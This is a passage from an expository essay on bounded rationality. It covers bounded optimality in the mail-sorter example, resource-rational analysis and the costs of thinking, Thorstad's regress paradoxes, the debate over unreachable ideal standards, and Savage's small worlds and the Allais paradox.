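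Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian could not yet say which.

They could find the best program for a simpler machine, which reads the address on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways to read an address:

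| Procedure | Time | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If every second costs a fixed amount, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that cost. The problem is more interesting if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slow procedure then has only a 0.3 chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one is worth

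0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25,

because the machine has the quick result if the letter arrives between the second and seventh seconds, and the medium result if it arrives later. No sequence does better, although the medium procedure on its own does equally well.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks. There are about a trillion ways to select some of them and run them from fastest to slowest, but their method finds the best selection in roughly a million steps. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

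### Allowing for a faster machine

Small changes to a machine can change which program is best for it, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some constant *k*, its worst result on a machine *k* times faster is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. This has to hold for all environments above some level of complexity. Roughly, a faster computer is enough to make up for any flaws in the program's design.

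With this allowance, one program can handle every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. For the mail sorter, no procedure finishes within 1 second, the quick one is best for both 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8. The combined program therefore runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one.

On a machine four times faster, the combined program reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5, so the combined program is ahead throughout.

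A speed-up of four is always enough. Suppose the next letter arrives after 5 seconds. The program for the 8-second deadline is at least as good as anything the original machine could have finished in 5 seconds. That program and all the earlier ones together take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, so less than 4 seconds on the faster one. In general, the first deadline in the series that is at least as long as the actual one is less than twice as long. Running every program up to that point takes less than twice that deadline, and so less than four times the actual one.

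The machine also needs a rule for when to stop, unless the arrival of the next letter interrupts it. When each second of delay lowers the value of the result, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level and let it stop at the first result that reaches it. This resembles Simon's satisficing, except that they set the level by calculating what the best program would achieve with the same loss per second.

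But a bounded agent may have no faster machine. On the original machine, the combined program finishes the slow procedure only after 11 seconds, by which time the next letter has always arrived. Its value is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, well below the best sequence's 0.25. An engineer who doesn't know the deadlines might accept that loss, but the two programs are equally good by the standard itself.

### Resource-rational analysis

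Psychologists have used the same idea to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thought as the best use of limited computing resources. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the resource-rationality of a strategy in a given environment as

expected utility of the resulting choices − expected cost of the thinking.

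A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy that the agent's brain can carry out has a higher value. To apply this, a researcher describes a problem people face, assumes which mental operations they can perform and how much time and effort those take, works out the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions.

People tend to give too much weight to extreme events, which come to mind easily. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests this may be a rational use of limited time. Suppose one car journey in 1,000 ends in a crash that costs $10,000, so the average cost is $10. If a driver imagines ten journeys, with crashes as likely as they are in reality, there is a 99% chance that she will imagine no crash and put the cost at zero. If each journey she imagines has a 50% chance of being a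 crash, and she reduces the weight of each crash to allow for this, her estimate will usually be between $6 and $14. But if she doesn't reduce the weights enough, she will overestimate the danger.

Researchers also use resource-rational analysis to find strategies that people could learn. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* treats the choice of what to think about next as a decision problem. At each point the agent can run another computation, which carries a penalty, or stop and receive the payoff it expects from acting on its current beliefs. A computer that solves this problem can look several computations ahead, so it would not make the mistake of stopping after one sample because the second is worthless on its own.

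### Charging for thought or limiting memory

Halpern and colleagues compare two ways of building an agent's limits into decision theory. The first lets her choose any program but subtracts the cost of the resources it uses from her payoff. Suppose she gains $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 for passing. If she thinks a quick test is right two times in three, using it is worth about $333 minus the cost of her time. A slow test that is always right may be worth less than passing once the cost of her time is subtracted.

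Halpern and colleagues allow this agent to give some credence to states in which a number is prime when in fact it isn't, so their model doesn't require logical omniscience. But she still has to know how much credence to give each of these states, and to choose the program she expects to do best. In the model she makes that choice without effort, though it would take a real agent some effort.

A standard that subtracts utility for thinking can lead an agent to ignore late evidence. Suppose a juror gains 1 unit of utility for the right verdict, each witness points to the right verdict 70% of the time, and listening to a witness reduces her utility by 0.02. If she has to decide in advance how many to hear, the best number is five, which makes her right 84% of the time for a net gain of 0.74. Seven witnesses would raise her accuracy to 87% but lower her net gain to 0.73. She therefore ignores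 every witness after the fifth, which gives first impressions too much weight.

The other approach limits what the agent can remember instead of penalizing it for thinking. Andrea Wilson modelled an agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that can change state when it receives a signal. The best such machine for reaching a single verdict has its states in a line, from the strongest belief in innocence to the strongest belief in guilt. It ignores all but the strongest signal on each side, and it rarely leaves either end once it gets there.

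Suppose two jurors each have five states, numbered from 0 for innocent to 4 for guilty, and start in states 1 and 2. Early testimony for the defence moves them to 0 and 1. Later testimony points to guilt and moves the second juror up to 4, but the first stays at 0. They have heard the same evidence and reached opposite verdicts. Someone with unlimited memory would count all the testimony, and its order would make no difference.

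An agent with a small memory can do well. Halpern and colleagues simulated a choice between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Conditions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each round, and the agent got clues about them only by choosing the risky option. An agent who always knew the conditions would earn an average of 0.5 a round. An automaton with five states earned more than 0.4, and one with two states earned more than 0.15.

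Charging for thinking suits an agent who could think for longer if it were worthwhile. If she can't get more memory at all, a fixed limit is more suitable. Both models assume that the agent optimises within her limits. The economist Roy Radner distinguished models like these, which add costs to otherwise standard optimisation, from models in which the agent doesn't optimise at all. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) summarises his work.

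### Who looks for the best program?

Finding the best way to think can be harder than the problem the agent is thinking about. Russell and Subramanian make this point about choosing the best series of computations for a single decision, and searching for the best program can be just as hard. They succeeded with the mail sorter because it had only 40 procedures to combine. Halpern and colleagues proved that their automata approach the best possible earnings as memory grows and conditions change less often, but they could not work out what the best automaton of a given size looks like.

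One reply is that the agent doesn't have to do the searching itself. An engineer can spend months designing a mail sorter because the machine will sort millions of letters. This is a good answer for machines with a stable task. Evolution may have done some of the searching for animals and people, but it could only select among the variants that arose, for the environments their ancestors lived in. So we have little reason to think that a modern investor's habits are the best her brain could run.

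Learning is another way to search for a good program. Russell and Subramanian prove that a sorter can learn its procedures from experience and come close to the best program. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one that takes the same time, and the estimates of their quality are also within 0.01, the resulting program is within 0.03 of the optimum. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a related approach, in which researchers limit a neural network's resources by making it smaller and use training to search for a good way to learn within those limits.

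In both cases the learning happens outside the agent and uses resources that don't count against its own. A person has to learn with the same brain and hours she needs for everything else. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that when learning is part of the agent, there may be no stable best program, and the agent may have to keep rewriting itself.

### Choosing the environment and the costs

Bounded optimality is relative to a set of environments that somebody has to choose. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the slow procedure is worth 0.7, and the sequence that was best for unpredictable arrivals is worth only 0.5. The scoring matters too. If the quiz player loses a point for each wrong answer and takes 10 seconds to enter an answer, she should take five samples instead of one.

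The designer who evaluates the programs therefore needs probabilities for the environments and utilities for the results. The bounded optimal program itself may contain neither and may give incoherent answers. Expected utility theory is still the standard, but the designer applies it to programs instead of the agent applying it to acts. If the designer's credences about the environment are wrong, the program she judges best may do badly.

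The costs are harder to determine. Suppose a psychologist finds that people take three samples per question. Three is optimal if entering an answer takes between about 34 and 55 times as long as taking a sample, so he could conclude that it does, and that people are behaving optimally. If he may choose any costs, he can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Halpern and colleagues note that one can make an agent choose a particular automaton "simply by charging appropriately for the number of states".

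The theory predicts behaviour only if the costs are set independently of that behaviour. The psychologist could measure how long a sample takes, or estimate the cost from one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Even a partial restriction on the costs helps. If time is the only cost, two samples can never be the best number, however much time is valued, because two are no more accurate than one and take longer. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models a learner with limits on both how complex a pattern she can retain and how much she can search for it. Two adjustable limits can fit a wide range of behaviour, so predicting behaviour in new tasks tests such a model better than fitting behaviour in old ones.

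### Thinking about how long to think

Suppose the quiz player who needs 10 seconds to enter an answer spends one second before every question deciding how many samples to take. Even if she always chooses the best number, which is one, she will score 1,740 points in ten hours, compared with 1,800 for guessing. If she instead spends the first ten minutes working out the best number and then sticks to it, she will score about 1,867. Choosing a policy works better because those ten minutes are spread over thousands of questions.

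But she might then ask whether ten minutes was the right amount of time to spend on that. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the regress problem. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can also consider which method to use, how to choose that method, and so on without end. If a rational choice at one level requires a rational choice at the next, it seems she can never begin.

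Some theorists have tried to prove that the infinite hierarchy of problems settles on a single answer. Thorstad doubts that such a hierarchy has much to do with a bounded agent's situation, and notes that one attempt produced a solution only for agents who do the same thing whatever the circumstances.

His other paradox is that sensible ways of deciding can lead to choices that look irrational. A woman wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, has at least three stars, includes breakfast and is within five miles of her conference. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books the first one that qualifies, which costs nearly $150 and is barely satisfactory. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, saying that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

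Thorstad considers two common solutions. One is to call any act rational if it results from rational deliberation, as Simon did in 1976. Thorstad objects that this excuses too much. Many people who hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, say the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Relying on quick answers may be a good policy in general, but this answer is still a mistake, and people usually withdraw it when someone explains why.

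The other option is to lower the standard, so that any satisfactory act is rational. The philosopher Michael Slote applied this to a house seller who could get a higher price at no extra risk or delay, but declines it because the lower price is good enough. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down the extra money could be rational. Simon's house seller had a better reason to accept a lower offer, since she could not have both offers at once.

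Thorstad instead keeps the maximising standard and applies it separately at each level. The rational room to book is the one with the highest expected utility, and the rational method for choosing a room is the one with the highest expected utility once the time and effort of using it are counted. The woman used a rational method and booked the wrong room. The regress is no longer a problem, because each level has its own answer and she can act without solving them all. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels, since they have no deliberate control over the rest.

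This removes the paradoxes. It doesn't tell the quiz player how long to spend choosing a method, but it does clarify how to judge the result. With one sample per question, she gives the less probable answer 30% of the time. On Simon's view those answers are rational, while on Thorstad's they are errors produced by a good method. Both views recommend the same method, but Thorstad's better explains why she should change an answer if a friend points out, before she enters it, that it's the less likely one.

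## Should a standard that nobody can meet guide anyone?

Thorstad judges the quiz player's answers by a standard the player can't always meet, because she has no direct access to her own credence of 0.7. Writers on rationality disagree about whether such a standard is useful to someone like her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defends unreachable standards in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. His main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, whether or not anyone knows it. A walker with a poor memory may not be able to follow that path. She may do best to keep her left hand on the wall, which will get her out if the walls connect the entrance to the exit.

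Suppose the owner of the maze truthfully tells her that the shortest path goes right at the next junction. Yudkowsky thinks she should still go left, because if she lets go of the wall even once, she may start following a disconnected island of walls and circle it forever. But the shortest path still exists, and knowing that her own route is probably longer might prompt her to write a phone app that counts her steps and maps the maze.

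Another of his examples is Carnot's limit on how much of its heat an engine can turn into work. The limit applies to every heat engine, including those whose designers have never heard of it. Yudkowsky says the same of the coherence theorems. Someone who is incoherent in a certain way is following a dominated strategy, even if she doesn't mind or lacks the computing power to do better. Thornley's review of the theorems showed that this is true only under conditions such as complete preferences. But where the conditions hold, Yudkowsky is right that the result is a fact rather than advice.

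The essay quotes a Twitter exchange in which David Chapman, who writes about the limits of formal reasoning, took a different view. He suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether "a normative theory that can't be achieved, even in principle, is a good thing". In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter on his website Meaningness, Chapman uses "rationality" for systematic, formal ways of thinking and "rationalism" for exaggerated beliefs about their power, which usually involve some guarantee of correctness. He is not against rationality, which he regards as a bag of tricks that suit different situations.

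The writer Julia Galef took a position in between. She thinks there is one correct normative model in theory and no single rule that approximates it in practice, but that people can collect tricks that seem to bring them closer to it. For example, taking more small risks will probably raise one's expected value. Suppose a woman can win $110 on heads or lose $100 on tails. The bet is worth $5 to her on average, and if she takes a hundred like it, she has about a 69% chance of coming out ahead. Expected value gives her a reason to call taking such bets an improvement, but only observation can show whether people really turn down too many of them.

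Yudkowsky ends by recommending both styles of thinking, depending on the context. That seems to concede the argument to the toolbox view, since Chapman advises choosing a method to suit the context. Yudkowsky answers that the laws of thermodynamics still hold during a game of tennis, even though it would be a bad time to think about them.

### Four things to do with an ideal

Some of this disagreement goes away once one asks what the ideal is for.

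A standard that nobody can meet can still guide people by setting an upper limit. Suppose an inventor claims that her engine turns 60% of its heat into work while running between 600 and 300 kelvin (about 327 °C and 27 °C). Carnot's limit for those temperatures is 1 − 300/600 = 50%, so an investor can turn her down without looking at the drawings, even though nobody can build an engine that reaches 50%.

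An ideal can also show how much a method could be improved, though it isn't needed to rank two methods. Suppose the left-hand rule gets the walker out of the maze in 400 metres and the app gets her out in 250. She can tell that the app is better without knowing the length of the shortest path. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to ideal theories in political philosophy, arguing that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. But if the walker learns that the shortest path is 200 metres, she knows that a better app could save her at most 50. A lower bound on the path's length would be nearly as useful, as it was for the museum with its cameras.

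It matters whether one judges an approximation by its results or by its resemblance to the ideal. Under LessWrong's definition of law-thinking, people evaluate approximations by how well they match the optimal criteria. Yudkowsky is more careful, because he judges an app by the length of its path and not by how many of its turns match the ideal route. The walker who goes right on the owner's advice matches the ideal at one more junction but may never get out. Galef's position on her tricks seems sound if "closer to the ideal" means better expected results, but if it means a closer resemblance, the theorem of the second best is a reason to doubt it.

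A third use is to locate waste. Carnot's ideal engine loses no heat through its walls, so a designer whose engine falls short of the limit might start by insulating the combustion chamber. But not every departure from the ideal is waste. An engine could reach Carnot's limit only by running infinitely slowly, and would then deliver no power. Similarly, the quiz player who takes unlimited samples scores no points, even though her accuracy is the best possible.

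Finally, an ideal can serve as a procedure to follow. If the owner gives the walker a map that marks the shortest path, she can follow it. Without a map, she can't carry out the instruction "take the shortest path". Savage raised this problem for his own theory with the example of the remote digit of π. In the same passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking. He said he was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

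Of the four uses of a standard, only using it as a recipe requires the agent to be able to meet it. Chapman's doubt is convincing for that use, but much less convincing when the standard is used as a ceiling.

### What counts as distance?

Yudkowsky's claim that the maze has a shortest path depends on first defining distance. Most people can agree to measure it in metres. But the shortest path may include stairs, which makes it useless to someone in a wheelchair, and a cyclist might reach the exit sooner by riding around the outside. Yudkowsky mentions both cases himself and accepts that the shortest path is best only for someone who cares only about distance.

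Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Euclid's axioms work well for small triangles on the ground but fail for large ones, because the earth is round. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270° instead of 180°. Binmore concludes that axioms which have worked in one environment need fresh evidence before anyone relies on them in another.

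There are several ways to measure how far reasoning is from the ideal. If a forecaster's employer pays her by her Brier score, that score is the measure to use for her job. Yudkowsky adds, correctly, that no way of updating on evidence has a better expected score than Bayes's rule, but this expectation is calculated using the agent's own starting credences.

Suppose two doctors see a test result that is ten times as likely if the patient has a certain disease. One started with a credence of 0.5 in the disease and the other with 0.01. After applying Bayes's rule, the first has a credence of about 0.91 and the second about 0.09. Each can prove that her update was the best possible, but only as judged by her own initial credence, so they are using different standards. They can compare how accurate their credences were once they find out whether the patient has the disease, but the patient needs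 treatment before then.

More measurement doesn't always help, because different measures of incoherence can rank two people differently, as Ann and Ben's credences showed. With decisions, people also want different things. So people agree on a measure of distance in tasks where they have fixed the scoring beforehand, such as forecasting tournaments and games, but not for a career or a marriage. The maze is a good analogy for tasks with fixed scoring, but for careers and marriages it assumes much of what is in dispute.

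### Judging without advising

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends unreachable standards as a way to evaluate beliefs, not as instructions. She thinks norms such as logical omniscience, coherent credences and never forgetting evidence apply to everybody, even though nobody satisfies them.

Carr argues that what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse, and on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Suppose a woman's library books are due at six o'clock, and at 5:40 she is still an hour away. She ought to return them by six, and she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because the second holds her lateness fixed and the first does not. Similarly, a person ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. In Carr's view, ideal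 and everyday standards share one ranking and differ only in which human limitations they hold fixed.

The traditional objection is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Under a related principle, which the philosopher Patrick Bondy calls Guidance, a reason for a belief or action must be able to guide the person deliberating about it (Syndicate, *Symposium Introduction*). Fantl (2023), in *Guidance and mainstream epistemology*, quotes Mark Webb's complaint that the principles epistemologists develop "are of no use in helping people in their ordinary epistemic practices". Fantl himself argues that at least one form of traditional epistemology can offer guidance.

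Carr replies that "can" has many meanings. Someone who could grasp her ankles in a backbend after a few years of stretching can do it in one sense and can't in another. Delusions also count against the principle that "ought" implies "can". Some people believe that one of their own limbs belongs to somebody else, and they invent elaborate stories to explain away any proof that it's theirs. They may be unable to believe anything else, but their belief is still irrational.

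This is a good reply about beliefs, but actions are different. As Carr notes, Jeff Bezos might have a duty to give $123 billion to charity, which people without that much money don't have. One can keep both intuitions by judging the belief separately from the believer. The person who had ten seconds to decide whether 8,051 is prime gave it a credence of 0.5, and 0 would have been better, since 8,051 isn't prime. But she doesn't deserve criticism for it, and telling her to be logically omniscient would not have helped.

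Carr defends the ideal by arguing that every lower standard is partly a matter of convention. She imagines someone who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four square numbers, directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, because the theorem follows from the axioms, yet most people would call it a lucky guess.

Carr explains this reaction with an idea from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. People depend on each other's word, so they need a shared set of reasoning rules small enough for everyone to learn and check. Many sets would work equally well, and which one a community adopts is arbitrary. Which failings it excuses is also somewhat arbitrary. People forgive a limited memory but not an inflated opinion of one's own driving, although both are common and can improve with effort. Carr concludes that only the ideal standard,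 which makes no allowance for human limits, avoids this arbitrariness.

However, a convention can be arbitrary and still very useful, like driving on the right. Ideal standards probably depend on convention too. Carr imagines two people who want to know whether all quokkas (small marsupials) have black noses. One needs to see 19 black-nosed quokkas to reach 80% confidence, and the other needs 23. Thinking faster wouldn't settle which of them is right. Carr acknowledges in a footnote that if convention has to settle such cases, some theories that philosophers normally count as ideal may be partly conventional.

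Carr's ideal is also a poor standard for comparing methods, because she accepts that the second-best option need not be the one closest to the best. She still gives it a role in a theory for limited people, alongside the psychology of their limitations and the conventions they live by. That may satisfy a philosopher explaining why people evaluate beliefs as they do, but it offers little help in choosing between two rough methods.

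Older ideals were more attainable. According to *Epistemology Idealized* (2013), epistemologists spent centuries describing an ideal that humans might hope to achieve and then charting how people ordinarily fall short of it. At least some people can follow such an ideal directly.

### Eggs and convertibles

Savage, whose theorem derives credences and utilities from preferences, knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) starts with the example of a man making an omelette, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten.

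| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The ideal agent in Savage's theory can list every act, state and consequence that matters to him, so he can look before he leaps. Savage contrasts this proverb with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of his life, to cover everything that might happen. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Someone who might learn thirty yes-or-no facts before the picnic would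 have to decide what to do in each of more than a billion combinations.

People therefore apply the theory to what Savage calls small worlds, in which they consider a few possibilities and ignore the rest. Savage could not give complete rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

Treating an uncertain prize as a definite one can have odd effects. In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones, who is thinking of buying a convertible, may treat owning the car as a definite outcome. But its value to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether someone in his family falls ill, and much else. Savage worked out a formula for how this mistake changes a person's apparent credences.

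Suppose Jones thinks that a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely, and that the car would be worth three times as much to him in a dry one. Someone offers him lottery tickets with the car as the prize. He will find a ticket that wins if the summer is dry exactly as good as a ticket with a 75% chance of winning whatever the weather, because

0.5 × 3 = 0.75 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1).

An observer who treats the car as a single fixed prize will conclude that Jones has a credence of 0.75 in a dry summer, when it is really 0.5. Jones always prefers having the car to not having it, and his choices among such tickets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. So an observer can misread an agent's credences even when the agent's choices are coherent within a small world.

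Binmore reads Savage as restricting his theory to small worlds, and accuses modern Bayesians of forgetting the restriction. But the harshest words in Savage's book are about planning a whole life, and he hoped that small decisions would have the same structure as that large one. So he may have been more optimistic than Binmore suggests.

Binmore's argument about large worlds doesn't depend on what Savage meant. In a small world, an agent can consider in advance every piece of information she might receive, so she has no reason to change her mind about what it would imply. She can't do this in a large world, so when something happens that she hadn't thought through, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, it may be wiser to think again than to apply Bayes's rule to her old credences. Consistency also isn't always worth what an agent would have to give up for it. Physicists know that quantum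 theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

Binmore thinks Bayesian decision theory is as good a modelling tool as any, and he has no objection to it in game theory, because a game is a small world almost by definition. He rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to make every decision. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King criticise the axiomatic approach at much greater length in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. Savage's son replied to them in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), where he quotes his father's two proverbs.

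### Checking and revising

A defender of the theory can say that a model doesn't have to be complete to be useful, as long as its user keeps checking and correcting it. Savage wanted to use his axioms mainly to police his own decisions for consistency. He reported that when he noticed circular preferences in himself, he felt as uncomfortable as he did about a logical contradiction, and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

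He had a famous chance to practise this in Paris, when the French economist Maurice Allais put some choices to him. A common version uses a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

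Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Within each pair, the two options pay the same on tickets 12–100. On tickets 1–11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. According to Binmore, Savage's own answers were inconsistent, and he revised them to be consistent when he learned this.

The table helps anyone who finds the sure-thing principle convincing by making the conflict easy to see, but it doesn't show which answer to change. Someone may also decide that she would hate to miss a guaranteed million and keep both answers. Savage admitted that he couldn't refute a person who preferred her own taste to his postulates.

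One can also revise the list of possibilities. If the man with the eggs isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette, Savage has him split each of his two states according to whether it does. If he wonders what he would eat if the omelette were ruined, he can add acts such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". Savage thought people could enlarge most small worlds in this way, without overwhelming difficulty, until the axioms held in them.

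This works for possibilities that someone has thought of. Hammond (2024), in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, notes that theorists usually assume the agent's model is complete and correct, and looks for a version of Bayesian rationality that applies when it isn't. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) studies learners who don't know every relevant aspect of their situation and keep their procedures open to new concepts.

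A made-up medical case shows why new possibilities are harder to handle. A doctor has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three diseases. She orders a test that comes back positive in 1% of patients with the first disease, 2% with the second and 1% with the third. The result is positive. By Bayes's rule, her credence in the second disease should rise to about 0.46, which makes it the leading diagnosis. Her credences are coherent and she has updated them correctly. But by her own numbers, a positive result had only a 1.3% chance, so she should suspect that the patient has something that isn't on her list.

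She could have reserved a credence of 0.05 for "some other disease" from the beginning. To update it, though, she would need to know how often the test is positive in patients with a disease she hasn't thought of. The axioms don't supply that number or the name of the missing disease. Still, writing down probabilities for the three diseases she considered made her more likely to notice that something was missing.
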